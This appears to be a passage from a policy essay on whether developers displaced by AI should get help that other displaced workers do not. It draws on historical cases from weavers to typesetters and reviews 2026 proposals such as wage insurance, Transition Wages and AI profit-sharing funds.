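Goedecke (2026), in *I don't know if my job will still exist in ten years*, calls the automation of software "some kind of cosmic justice", because good developers earned so much in the 2010s by writing code that automated other jobs. Goedecke finds it unseemly to grieve too much, and a bit silly for software engineers to complain. A separate reason for restraint is seniority. Goedecke, a senior engineer who already spends much of the day directing other people, expects to be among the last to lose their jobs and thinks junior and mid-level engineers will suffer first. This is a reason for senior developers to speak less about themselves and, if anything, to speak up for junior ones.

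Another developer, in msfjarvis.dev's *you are worth more than your work*, finds it "poetic" that the technology industry has finally automated itself, but still thinks it reasonable to worry about whether a promised career will exist. Admissions like these may also make people more willing to listen to developers. In experiments reported in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, people who acknowledged their past wrongdoing and expressed guilt regained only a modest amount of standing to blame others.

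The charge may appeal to people partly because it makes a good story. World of Weird Things' *why and how a.i. became the programmer's worst best friend* (2025) mocks the press for its love of stories about prosperous workers undone by their own work. "Cosmic justice" is also an odd name for this, because nobody who lost a job to software gains anything from it.

### Help for no trade, or for every trade

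A developer who was indifferent to the clerks and now wants help can become consistent by deciding either that society owes nothing special to anyone who loses work to a machine, developers included, or that it owed something to the clerks too. The charge of hypocrisy rules out helping only developers, unless someone can show a relevant difference between them and the clerks, but it doesn't settle which of the two positions to adopt.

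People can oppose helping displaced workers in any trade without accusing developers of hypocrisy. If a job is just a task that somebody needs done, it is good news when a machine does it more cheaply, and compensating the workers only slows the change. A reply to the forum post *in praise of job destruction* objects that most people don't inherit wealth, so a job is their main way to get a share of what the economy produces. This disagreement is about how much losing a job harms people and who should bear the loss, and it would be the same if developers had never automated anything.

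*The loom-maker's luddism*, the harshest criticism of developers' hypocrisy, favours help for workers in general, through better labour regulation, worker-owned businesses, and AI models that anyone can run. It agrees with Marx that the tragedy of machinery was that its owners captured the extra wealth, not that it replaced people. Ptacek chooses neither rule. He is unmoved by investors who talk about lamplighters and creative destruction, and admits he has no idea whether people will be better off.

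A filing clerk who lost a job in 1996 and got no help is no better off if a developer gets none in 2026, so denying developers help merely to be even-handed hurts them without helping the clerk. The clerk does have a fair complaint if the government taxes them to pay for a scheme that only developers can use. A scheme open to anyone who loses work to automation would largely meet that complaint, since some of the people still losing clerical jobs could use it too.

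Developers who accept the generous rule would also have to support it in practice while they are still employed and paying for it, and when their own software causes someone else's loss. For example, a developer who wants severance pay for their own team can ask for the same terms for the call centre staff their next project will replace.

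## What protection did earlier trades seek, and what did they get?

Displaced workers have seldom got help out of sympathy alone, and what a trade won depended mostly on what it could withhold. Nearly everyone who spoke about the British cotton weavers in Parliament felt sorry for them, but the weavers got nothing. New York's newspaper typesetters, whose long strike in the 1960s had weakened several papers that later closed, got jobs for life.

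| Trade | What workers asked for | What they could withhold | What they got | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton weavers, 1808–11 | Minimum pay, fewer entrants, public money | Almost nothing | A refusal | Weavers and their parishes |
| US telephone operators, from the 1920s | Little as a group | Almost nothing | A few other jobs at the company | Operators |
| West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | A share of the savings from machinery | Work at every port on the coast | Guaranteed pay and early pensions | Shipping employers |
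| New York typesetters, 1974 | Job security | A daily paper, though no longer reliably | Jobs for life | Publishers and would-be apprentices |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Limits on AI, more staff, higher pay | New scripts | Some of each | Studios |

### The weavers' petitions

In May 1808 a government minister, George Rose, asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill setting minimum rates for weaving cotton. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Rose said the weavers and their employers both wanted the bill, but admitted he had doubts about its principle.

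Speaker after speaker pitied the weavers but opposed the bill. Davies Giddy thought that high wages had drawn too many people into the trade and that a guaranteed minimum would draw in more. Sir Robert Peel, who owned cotton mills, blamed the loss of foreign markets. The Chancellor of the Exchequer expected that employers would keep only their best workers. Rose gave up the bill the same day. Nobody mentioned machines, which isn't surprising because Britain then had only a few hundred power looms.

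Weavers near Manchester met and issued a handbill about their sufferings, which The National Archives includes in *Why did the Luddites protest?* They continued to petition. According to Hansard, Rose suggested in February 1809 that magistrates might regulate weavers' pay, as they already did for silk workers, but he called a legal minimum "totally inadmissible".

Giddy's objection was serious. A minimum rate creates no extra weaving, so unless somebody also limited entry, more people would have competed for the same work. Some of the weavers' supporters seem to have understood this. In 1811 a Commons committee considered petitions from Manchester, Bolton, Paisley and other places. Its report, *On Petition of Several Weavers*, rejected every suggestion it had received, including public money and limits on the number of workers and on labour-saving machines. The committee argued that the case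 against new machines would once have been just as strong against the loom itself. It also feared that if Parliament helped one trade, it would have to help them all.

The weavers had no right to bargain collectively, as the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative points out, so they couldn't lawfully seek the same things from their employers. Rose claimed that employers supported a minimum rate, but any single employer who paid more than the others would have lost business to them. The weavers had no district-wide trade union or law that could have solved this problem.

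Parliament acted faster against the framework knitters who broke machines. *The Frame Breaking Act* of March 1812 set the death penalty for destroying stocking or lace frames, or the machinery that spun yarn for them, but did not cover power looms. It also made it an offence for anyone with a rented frame at home not to tell its owner within 24 hours of learning that somebody had damaged it. Some members of the House of Lords entered a formal protest, which Hansard reproduces, against a bill that punished all these offences with death.

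The law was temporary. In 1813 the UK Parliament replaced it with one that reduced the penalty to transportation, meaning exile to a penal colony for seven years or more. In 1817 another act, *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames*, brought back the death penalty.

### Telephone operators and their employer

A century later, American telephone operators had more legal freedom than the weavers but little more say over automation. AT&T did not need their agreement to install dial equipment, and a strike against it would have given the company another reason to install it quickly. Operators in New England won a strike over pay in 1919, but their union lost another strike in 1923 and never recovered.

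High turnover partly took the place of severance pay. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, and AT&T prepared each changeover for two or three years. At that rate, if it had replaced nobody for two years, only 36 of every 100 operators would have remained (100 × 0.6²). AT&T couldn't simply stop hiring, because a city needed its operators until the night of the changeover. But many of the women working that night had recently arrived and had not expected to stay long.

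Displaced telephone operators got little help. Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, a blog post about research by Feigenbaum and Gross, describes them as left to the mercy of AT&T. The company talked about retraining, but very few former operators later worked in other telephone jobs. In 1925 the *Indianapolis Star* reassured readers that 25 of the 250 women at one exchange were about to marry. Even if that was true, it left 225 who were not, and the two economists found no rise in marriage among displaced operators. Public policy offered little more. In 1956 a congressional committee on automation mainly recommended a growing economy that could absorb displaced workers.

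### How dockworkers sold their consent

Cargo handlers on the American West Coast did much better, because employers needed something from them. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had one agreement covering the whole coast, so a shipping company couldn't avoid a dispute by sending its ship to the next port. The union had also won rules that made machinery less worthwhile by limiting the weight of each sling load and requiring minimum gang sizes.

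The employers bought out many of these rules in October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed them to use labour-saving devices, change working methods and stop hiring men they didn't need. Dockworkers would no longer unload and reload cargo that arrived stacked on a pallet. In return, the employers set up a fund with $1.5 million they had already accumulated and $5 million a year for five and a half years. The total was $29 million, or about $2,900 for each of some 10,000 full-time men.

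The agreement guaranteed pay, though people often describe it as a job guarantee. If new methods, rather than slack trade, cut a man's hours below an agreed level, the fund would make up his wages. The fund also paid for early retirement. If it ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion, and employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a strike that broke the agreement. The guarantee covered "present fully registered" men, minus those who left, so a new recruit did not inherit a departing man's protection.

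The guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week was hardly needed at first. Ports were busy in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that about $13 million was left in the fund by 1966. The union voted to pay it out in bonuses of $1,200 a man, and the next contract dropped the guarantee. Then shipping containers spread, and hours fell. The union had to strike for months in 1971 and 1972 to win a guarantee back.

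The dockworkers' present contract still guarantees a weekly income to registered workers who can't get full-time work, according to the employers' own summary, the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025). The guarantee covers those who lose work to technology. The union has also secured the maintenance and repair of new cargo-handling equipment for its members. Dockworkers therefore get some of the work that automation creates, whereas British weavers never secured the mechanics' jobs in the mills.

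### Jobs for life at the New York papers

Typesetters turned a reporter's copy into metal type, and for decades newspapers could not print without them. In the 1880s, the Linotype machine, which cast a whole line of type at once, automated much of their work. Newspapers responded by printing more pages, so the number of jobs grew, according to *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), an article in the magazine of the postal union APWU.

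A newspaper is worth almost nothing a day late, so a strike hurt its owners immediately. In the winter of 1962–63 the New York typesetters, led by Bert Powers, helped shut down the city's papers for 114 days. According to *The Long Goodbye*, a history of the dispute, they won a weekly raise of $12.63, a shorter week and a promise to share the savings from machines that set type from punched tape. In exchange, the publishers could install the machines. The *Times* and the *Herald Tribune* doubled their price to ten cents, some readers never came back, and by 1967 the city had only three major dailies.

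By 1974 the strike, the typesetters' main weapon, was failing. When they struck the *Daily News* that May, the paper could print two million copies a day without them. Helen Zalph, a typesetter there, recalled in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft* that members of other unions crossed the picket lines and did some of the strikers' work. She called the settlement that followed "kind of a miracle".

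An agreement of 29 July 1974 let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting completely, while 1,785 typesetters kept their jobs, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The contract lasted eleven years, but the job guarantee lasted as long as each typesetter wanted to work. Union members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported. The *Times* printed its last issue set by Linotype in July 1978.

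Publishers probably agreed to this, even though one of them could already print during a strike, because it gave them speed and labor peace at a cost that fell every year. Zalph said in 1981 that half as many typesetters were doing almost double the work, which is nearly four times as much work each. The savings could cover the wages of people the papers no longer needed, and each retirement reduced that expense. The Washington *Post* signed a similar agreement in 1974, when it had about 1,000 typesetters. By 1980, after repeated buyout offers, it had about 500, and the last of them accepted severance shortly after 2000.

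Publishers kept the job guarantee, but the trade ended with the typesetters it protected. Because publishers had to keep their existing typesetters, the New York union could bring in hardly any younger members. Nationally, the typesetters' union fell from around 120,000 members in the late 1960s to 45,000 in 1986, when it merged into a larger one. The guarantee also didn't stop other people from doing typesetters' work. Zalph complained that reporters could now correct stories on their own screens, which was typesetters' work, and that nobody could see them do it. A developers' union would have the same trouble policing managers and accountants who ask an AI agent for a program.

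### What the Hollywood writers won

Film and television writers bargained over AI before it had taken much of their work. The Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023 for 148 days, and actors began their own strike in July. The three-year contract that ended the writers' strike doesn't ban AI, but it bars studios from treating AI as the author of a script or its output as source material. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft to improve therefore can't pay or credit the writer as if they were revising another writer's script. The studio must also disclose when material it gives a writer came from AI, and it can't require the writer to use AI.

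These rules remove much of the financial reason for replacing writers, but they don't guarantee anyone a job, because a studio can still commission fewer shows. The contract does set minimum numbers of writers for many series. This is unusual because it protects positions instead of named people, so a new writer can fill one of them, while a typesetter's guarantee could not be passed on. The American musicians' royalty fund also helped people who had never held one of the lost jobs.

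### Help for workers displaced by imports

A trade without bargaining power can sometimes get help from the government. The longest American experiment of this kind is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid income support and training costs for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but not for those who lost them to machines.

The difference probably has more to do with politics than with the harm involved. A president who wants lower tariffs needs votes in Congress, and unions could make their support conditional on help for workers hurt by trade. Leibenluft (2026) describes in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* how John F. Kennedy's promise of such a programme helped him win the unions' endorsement in 1960, and how Democrats insisted on expanding it in return for their votes on a trade bill in 2002. Employers don't need a vote to install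 machines, so workers displaced by machines have had no comparable chance to make demands.

Benefits under the 1962 law, combined with unemployment insurance, could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's wage for a year, or longer for people in training. But for more than six years officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, because applicants had to show that a trade agreement was the major cause of their loss. Congress loosened the rules in 1974 and tightened them in 1981. Unions called the programme "burial insurance". Economists estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

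Some developers have applied for this help. In 2003 the Department of Labor rejected a claim from staff whom Computer Sciences Corporation had laid off in Connecticut, saying they did not produce an "article". Two years later it was still arguing that software code counted as an article only on a physical medium such as a disk. After a court had sent the case back three times, the department reversed its position in its *Notice of Revised Determination On Remand* (2006). It accepted that the company had moved production of its financial software abroad and made everyone laid off since September 2002 eligible, three and a half years after the first of them had lost their jobs. The new policy would still not have covered these workers if an AI tool in Connecticut had replaced them.

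#### Did the training work?

Evaluating the programme is difficult because the workers who received help differed from those who did not. A 2012 study for the Labor Department compared participants with similar unemployed workers over four years and estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. The workers had lost their jobs shortly before the 2008 recession, so many finished training when few employers were hiring.

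Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided some of these problems by comparing workers whose cases went to lenient officials with workers whose cases went to strict ones. Some officials approved many more applications from the same industry than others did, and groups of workers were assigned to officials almost at random. Suppose a lenient official approves 80 percent of cases and a strict one 50 percent, and the lenient official's workers go on to earn $15,000 more on average. The extra 30 percent who got approval account for the whole difference, so approval was worth about $50,000 to each of them (15,000 / 0.3).

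The figures in this example are invented, but the result matches Hyman's estimate from records of about 300,000 workers. In those records, workers who got help gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained, but ten years later they had earned roughly $50,000 more in total than comparable workers whose applications were rejected. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In the areas with the highest unemployment, approval also made workers much more likely to change industry or move away.

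The yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, which Hyman attributes to short courses whose content went out of date. Training cost about $10,000 a year for two years, and extra unemployment benefits cost about $15,000 a year. Hyman estimates the return on this spending at 0 to 9.1 percent a year, but thinks it may be higher because some eligible workers never used the help. Hyman leaves open whether the results would hold for automation. AI seems likely to make a short course in a particular programming tool go out of date even sooner.

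Wage insurance had better results. From 2009 the programme offered workers over 50 up to $10,000 towards the gap between their old wage and a lower new one. Hyman and two other economists compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and found that the insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and paid for itself through taxes and lower benefits. It covered only people whose new job paid no more than $55,000 a year (later $50,000), so a developer whose salary fell from $150,000 to $100,000 would have got nothing.

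The programme's legal authority lapsed on 1 July 2022, and the Department of Labor has accepted no new petitions since. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were awaiting decisions that the department had no power to make, according to its *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025).

The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending the programme to jobs lost to technology, and the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a House bill from March, would revive the programme. Most recent bills in Congress about AI and jobs would do less. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026) counts six in the year to March 2026, mainly to collect better data and support training. A broader draft, the *Great American AI Act* (2026), lists a study of adjustment assistance for AI. The *National Workforce Transition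 Fund Act of 2026*, which reached the Senate in July, would set up a board to support training.

### Do developers have anything to withhold?

The dockworkers and the typesetters each had a union and could stop the business by striking. Developers have less of that power, because software keeps running when they stop work, whereas a typesetters' strike meant no paper the next morning. About 600 developers and other technical staff at the New York *Times* struck in November 2024, in the week of the presidential election. The site stayed up, and they went back after a week, still without a contract. They got one the following month, with pay rises and protection against dismissal without just cause.

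A longer strike would do more damage, because faults accumulate and few outsiders understand a company's own systems. Coding agents weaken this advantage too, since they can read an unfamiliar program quickly and write routine repairs. The *Daily News* typesetters learned how much bargaining power they had lost only when they went on strike. Developers will probably get better terms on AI if they bargain while companies still depend on them to check its work. They have less to trade than the dockworkers did, though, because few of them have rules restricting the use of AI that employers would need to pay them to give up.

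Most software developers have no union either, although KQED cites both AI and immigration enforcement as new reasons for Silicon Valley's office workers to join one. The 4,500 Google employees who asked for guaranteed severance used a petition, as the weavers had. Unlike the weavers, they have a legal right to organise, but without a union contract Google can refuse their request.

#### AI clauses in recent contracts

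Unionised developers have started to win terms on AI, especially in video games, where "developer" usually includes artists, designers and testers. Valentine (2026), in *Blizzard Workers Ratify Union Contract With Microsoft*, reports that 1,900 workers at the game company Blizzard won protections on AI and layoffs. According to PC Gamer's *Blizzard must now 'discuss, evaluate, and bargain' its AI usage*, the company has to negotiate with them over how it uses AI. A duty to bargain doesn't oblige either side to agree, however. Their route to a union was also unusual because Microsoft, which needed regulators' approval to buy Blizzard's parent company, promised in 2022 to stay neutral if the staff organised.

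Other clauses are stricter. The Associated Press's contract with its technology staff bars using generative AI to enable a layoff or eliminate a position, according to the News Media Guild's *Summary of Changes Technology Unit* (2024). To enforce this ban, the union would have to show that AI enabled the cut, but an employer can usually attribute the cut to its budget instead. Dockworkers faced the same question of cause in 1960, but they and their employers ran the fund jointly and could send disputes to an arbitrator.

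A strict clause is also easier to win from an employer with little use for AI. In October 2026 the seven unionised workers at a Washington bookshop got a promise that AI would not replace human labour, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026). The same promise would be harder to get from a software company, which would be giving up one of its main ways of cutting costs.

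Video game actors won a term in 2025 that developers might find more useful. After a strike of nearly a year, game companies agreed that performers could suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a future strike. This lets performers stop employers from using AI copies of them to get through a dispute, the way record companies relied on old recordings in the 1940s. A developers' union could ask for a similar limit on AI agents during a strike, but it would be harder to enforce because an agent doesn't imitate any one developer and the company's managers can use it too.

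#### Protection for whom?

The union agreements with the firmest guarantees protected people already in the trade but not newcomers. Similar agreements would suit developers badly at the moment, because so far experienced developers have mostly kept their jobs and the losses have fallen on beginners.

Suppose a company has 100 developers, 5 of whom leave each year, and it needs 3 percent fewer every year. In the first year it can hire 2 people without dismissing anyone, so a typesetters' guarantee would cost it nothing and make no difference to its staff or to graduates. If it needs 10 percent fewer each year instead, it wants 90 developers after the first year but must keep the 95 who remain, so the guarantee saves five jobs. The company then has no reason to hire anyone for as long as its needs shrink faster than people leave.

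Minimum staffing rules like those in the writers' contract would do more for beginners, and so would a fund open to people who never got a first job. Unions have less reason to fight for these measures because the people who would gain most are not yet members and can't vote on the contract.

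## Should displaced developers be treated differently from other workers?

New York's typesetters got jobs for life because they had once been able to stop a newspaper from printing. That bargaining power explains their settlement, but it gives a government no reason to favor them over other workers. A public scheme that pays displaced developers more than displaced payroll clerks needs a reason that applies to developers but not to clerks.

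### If the winners could pay the losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a rule for judging changes that help some people and hurt others. A change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose AI makes software cheaper, so that ten million customers each save $10 a year, while 400 developers each lose $100,000 a year. The customers gain $100 million and the developers lose $40 million. The customers could cover the whole loss and still keep $6 each, so the change counts as an improvement under this rule.

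Automation can pass Kaldor's compensation test even if the customers who gain pay the displaced developers nothing, because the test adds up dollars regardless of who gets them. Few people notice a saving of $10, but someone who loses $100,000 may lose their house. If the customers fully compensate the developers, nobody is worse off. If they don't, someone has to judge whether many tiny gains outweigh a few large losses. Kaldor thought economists had no special authority to say whether the compensation should be paid.

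Hicks hoped that most people would gain from enough of these changes to come out ahead in the end. That may hold for people whose losses are small, but cheaper cloth could not compensate a handloom weaver whose pay fell by two-thirds between 1806 and 1830.

The economist Donald Boudreaux argues that the winners from economic change owe the losers nothing. In *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?* he distinguishes losing something you own from bearing a cost of taking part in a competitive economy. A customer who changes bakeries, for example, takes nothing that belonged to the first baker. *More on the difference between losses and costs* (2023), on his blog Cafe Hayek, extends the point to all economic change, which creates winners and losers whether it comes from foreign trade or a cheaper way of making aluminium. If he is right, the same applies to AI, and displaced developers have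 no special claim to compensation. His argument still leaves room for public insurance that covers everyone, since people also insure themselves against fires that are nobody's fault.

Michael Trebilcock, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, gives a more practical reason to compensate people who lose from a change. He argues that major reforms become politically possible when leaders soften the costs of the transition and appeal to people's values as well as their interests. In an extract from his book *Dealing with Losers* (2014), published in Policy Options, he stresses help aimed at specific groups. On this view, the case for paying a group is strongest when it could otherwise block a change that benefits most people. Developers can't block AI any more than the weavers could block the power loom, so this is a weak reason to compensate either group. It would become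 stronger if office workers in general turned against AI, but it would then apply to all of them.

### Need and the size of the loss

Developers' average pay of about $148,000 is the most obvious argument against helping displaced developers first. *What Deindustrialization Did to Men, AI May Do to Women* cites Molly Kinder, who studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution, as saying that the jobs most exposed to automation include millions of clerical and customer service jobs held by women with a high school education. She mentions payroll clerks, legal secretaries and medical coders. Most of these workers have less to fall back on than a senior developer.

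Developers' high pay is a weaker argument against helping graduates who never got a first job, because they had no salary to save from. Weavers in 1830 were much poorer than developers are today, but so were the women in the same villages who had lost their spinning work. Need is therefore a reason to help anyone poor enough to qualify, whatever their occupation.

The size of the potential loss supports treating some developers differently. A fall in pay as steep as the weavers' would take a developer from $148,000 to about $46,000. Losses that large do happen to professionals. Kinder, in *The messy middle*, describes a senior American aid official, nearly fifty, who faced a 60 percent pay cut to start again as a teacher, and a semiconductor engineer in their sixties who now drives for Uber. Neither lost their job to AI, but Kinder sees both cases as previews of displacement by AI. She expects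 most jobs to survive and the losses to fall mainly on some of the best-paid ones, according to beSpacific's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*.

A developer whose income also falls by 60 percent has lost the same share as the aid official, so it would be hard to explain to the official why only the developer gets help. A large loss is a reason to give someone more financial help, whatever their trade or the cause of the loss.

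### The advice to learn to code

A better argument for special treatment is that developers did what their governments told them to do. England put programming into the school curriculum from the age of five in 2014. In January 2016 President Obama called computer science a basic skill and asked Congress for $4 billion to teach it. Joe Biden, campaigning in New Hampshire in 2019, said that anyone who could throw coal into a furnace could learn to program. As late as 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected jobs for software developers and testers to grow by 25 percent over ten years. The number of American bachelor's degrees in computing rose from about 40,000 in 2010 to more than 100,000 in 2022.

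Nobody in government urged people to become weavers, and Davies Giddy told Parliament that too many had. Government encouragement to enter the trade therefore distinguishes developers from workers in at least one earlier trade.

Government advice to study computing is still a fairly weak reason to treat displaced developers differently. Advice is not a promise, and people who followed it in 2013 had about a decade of high pay. It did most harm to students who chose computing just before hiring fell. Governments also gave similar advice to other students. According to *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026), American governments since Clinton's have promoted higher education as the way into well-paid work. An accounting graduate who can't find a job therefore has much the same complaint.

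The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gives a reason not to compensate people even when they relied on the government. His paper *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) is about changes in government policy, such as a tax reform that makes a building less valuable. He argues that uncertainty about policy is much like any other uncertainty, which governments normally leave to the market. Compensation acts as free insurance, and people who have it do too little to avoid the risk.

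Suppose a student is choosing between software and nursing. Software will pay $3 million over a lifetime if the trade survives and $1 million if it collapses. The two outcomes are equally likely, so it pays $2 million on average. Nursing will certainly pay $2.2 million. Without compensation, the student has good reason to choose nursing. If the government promises to make up any loss, software pays $3 million either way, so the student chooses it, and taxpayers have a 50% chance of owing $2 million.

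Kaplow's argument fits the weavers well. Tens of thousands more people joined the trade while pay was falling, and a promise of compensation would probably have attracted even more. The argument is weaker for an 18-year-old who chose computing in 2020, because an investor can own shares in many buildings, but a student has one career and no insurer sells a policy against choosing the wrong one. That is a reason for the government to offer partial cover, so that students still consider the risk. The same reasoning applies to future nurses and accountants, who can't buy such a policy either.

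The remaining reason to treat displaced developers differently is the government's own interest in people trusting its advice. If it now wants young people to train as nurses, it has some reason to show that it helps those who followed its last recommendation. This could justify a retraining grant for recent computing graduates, but hardly an income for senior developers.

### The code that trained the tools

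Developers also wrote code used to train the tools that compete with them, but many of the people who wrote it still have work, and many jobless graduates wrote almost none of it. If AI companies owe something for the code, they owe it to the people who wrote it, whether or not they have lost work.

Developers also weren't the only people whose work went into language models. *The loom-maker's luddism* says these models are perhaps the most direct embodiment so far of what Marx called the "general intellect", a society's accumulated knowledge, since companies made them from nearly everything people have written. The power loom also drew on techniques that generations of weavers had worked out, though no weaver in 1820 could have shown which part was theirs. Developers would be easier to pay because public code usually carries its author's name.

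The payments would be small, though. GitHub had passed 100 million accounts by 2023, so a fund as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books would pay about $15 per account. Contributing to training data is therefore a reason to pay authors a royalty, or to give the whole public a share in AI profits, but it is a poor basis for supporting people who have lost their jobs.

### Developers as a test case

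If AI displaces developers before lawyers and accountants, governments could try out policies on developers first and learn which ones work. Power looms, for example, replaced handloom weavers in cotton decades before they did so in Ulster linen, so a scheme to help cotton weavers in the 1820s would have shown Parliament how to help linen weavers in the 1850s.

But developers may be a misleading sample. A retraining course that suits people who have spent years learning new programming tools may not suit payroll clerks, so a trial in both occupations would be more informative. A good trial also needs a comparison group, so some displaced developers would have to go without the help being tested. The chance to run such a trial is a reason to start early with developers, but not to be more generous to them.

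### What protecting developers would cost

When a government protects a trade, other people pay for it. Suppose an AI tool does a developer's work for $100,000 a year less than the developer costs. A rule that keeps the developer in the job costs the employer or its customers $100,000 every year. If the developer instead moves from a job paying $150,000 to one paying $100,000, the government could pay half the difference for two years, which would cost $50,000 in total. This costs less than protecting the job, and customers still get the cheaper software.

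Requiring a licence to write software would be one way to protect developers. About 24 percent of American workers already hold a licence or certification, according to Anthropic (2026), whose economic policy framework cites evidence that licensing requirements reduce employment and raise prices without making people better off overall. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it would lose customers if only licensed people could write software. A licence might still be justified for software that runs railways or hospitals, but its purpose would be to protect passengers and patients rather than developers. It would also be an obstacle for beginners, who are the ones struggling to enter the field.

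Developers can also move to other work more easily than the weavers could. Diessner and colleagues note that people with general, high-level skills usually spend less time unemployed. This argument is weaker if AI reaches many office jobs at once, but that applies to everyone in those jobs, not only developers.

### Help for a trade, a cause or any loss

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the many recent policy proposals "a soup, not a plan". Few single out developers, and the proposals differ mainly in whether workers have to show that AI caused their job loss.

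In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden released a draft bill that combines support for unemployed workers in general with extra help for those displaced by AI. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and create an allowance for people outside the regular unemployment system, such as gig workers. It would also pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that ordinary benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, and that Transition Wages could add as many as 26 more weeks. The bill has little chance of passing while Democrats are in the minority.

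Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes two layers of support. One would give workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other would pay everyone a small "Digital Dividend" from a tax on the digital sector. The government could raise the dividend if jobs became permanently scarce.

Four people who need work would fare differently under these approaches.

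| Form of help | Developer dismissed because of AI | Computing graduate never hired | Payroll clerk replaced by AI | Baker whose shop closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund for developers only | Yes | Only if the rules count graduates | No | No |
| Transition Wages | Yes, while retraining | No, having lost no job | Yes, while retraining | No |
| Ordinary unemployment benefits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
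| Wage insurance for all | Yes, in a worse-paid job | No | Yes, in a worse-paid job | Yes, in a worse-paid job |

Administrators of a fund for developers have to decide who is a developer, which is difficult because employers often change job titles. Administrators of a scheme for people displaced by AI have to decide what caused each dismissal. Officials took more than three years to settle whether one group of developers had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and AI's effect is harder to separate from the effects of over-hiring or interest rates. Two developers could leave the same company in the same month with the same losses, but only the one whose manager wrote "AI" on the form would get the extra 26 weeks.

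Help for everyone can overlook a crisis in one trade. If 500,000 developers lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment in an American labour force of about 170 million would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little on its own to trigger Wyden's 52 weeks. A better trigger is how long each person has been out of work. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) describes a September bill that takes this approach. It would create paid jobs for the country's 2 million long-term unemployed, whatever put them out of work.

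Wage insurance also responds to the individual's loss. Robert Litan argued in a 2016 Brookings release that it gets people back to work quickly and softens the pay cut. In October 2026 he published a costed plan for "transition insurance" against disruption from AI. The American trial for workers over 50 paid for itself, but Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Without a cap, wage insurance pays the most to the best-paid. If it covers half the pay cut, a developer whose salary falls from $150,000 to $100,000 gets $25,000 a year, and a clerk whose salary falls from $45,000 to $35,000 gets $5,000. A cap of $10,000 a year would cut the developer's payment by more than half and leave the clerk's unchanged.

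Longer unemployment benefits don't help people who have never had a job, because American benefits depend on a record of recent work. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* says these benefits were not designed to carry workers through large structural changes. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for entrants who can't find work after a documented search, but only in a downturn with about 10 percent unemployment. Losses among developers have so far fallen mainly on entrants, so a payment like this would help more at present than longer benefits would.

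#### A share in AI profits

Several proposals would make the AI industry pay for jobs or training. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would set up an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund". Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) say the fund would pay for training and a stronger safety net, including for people just starting out.

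Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies. Young adults entering work and people in the occupations most exposed to AI would get priority. This priority is hard to defend because many people in exposed occupations may not have lost their jobs. A 45-year-old developer with a secure job would get an account before an unemployed baker. The accounts would also grow slowly, as Anthropic admits. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 in five years, which is far too little to replace a salary.

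Governments can charge employers for layoffs without asking why they happened. Companies that lay off more people already pay more into some social insurance programmes, but AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that limits on the increase often let them avoid the full cost. Raising those limits would make a company that replaced half its developers pay more of that cost, on the same terms as a company that closed a warehouse.

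Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, oppose all such spending, arguing that earlier programmes did little for workers changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else. Hyman's evidence on trade assistance is more favourable, though the gains faded.

### Whom the public wants to help

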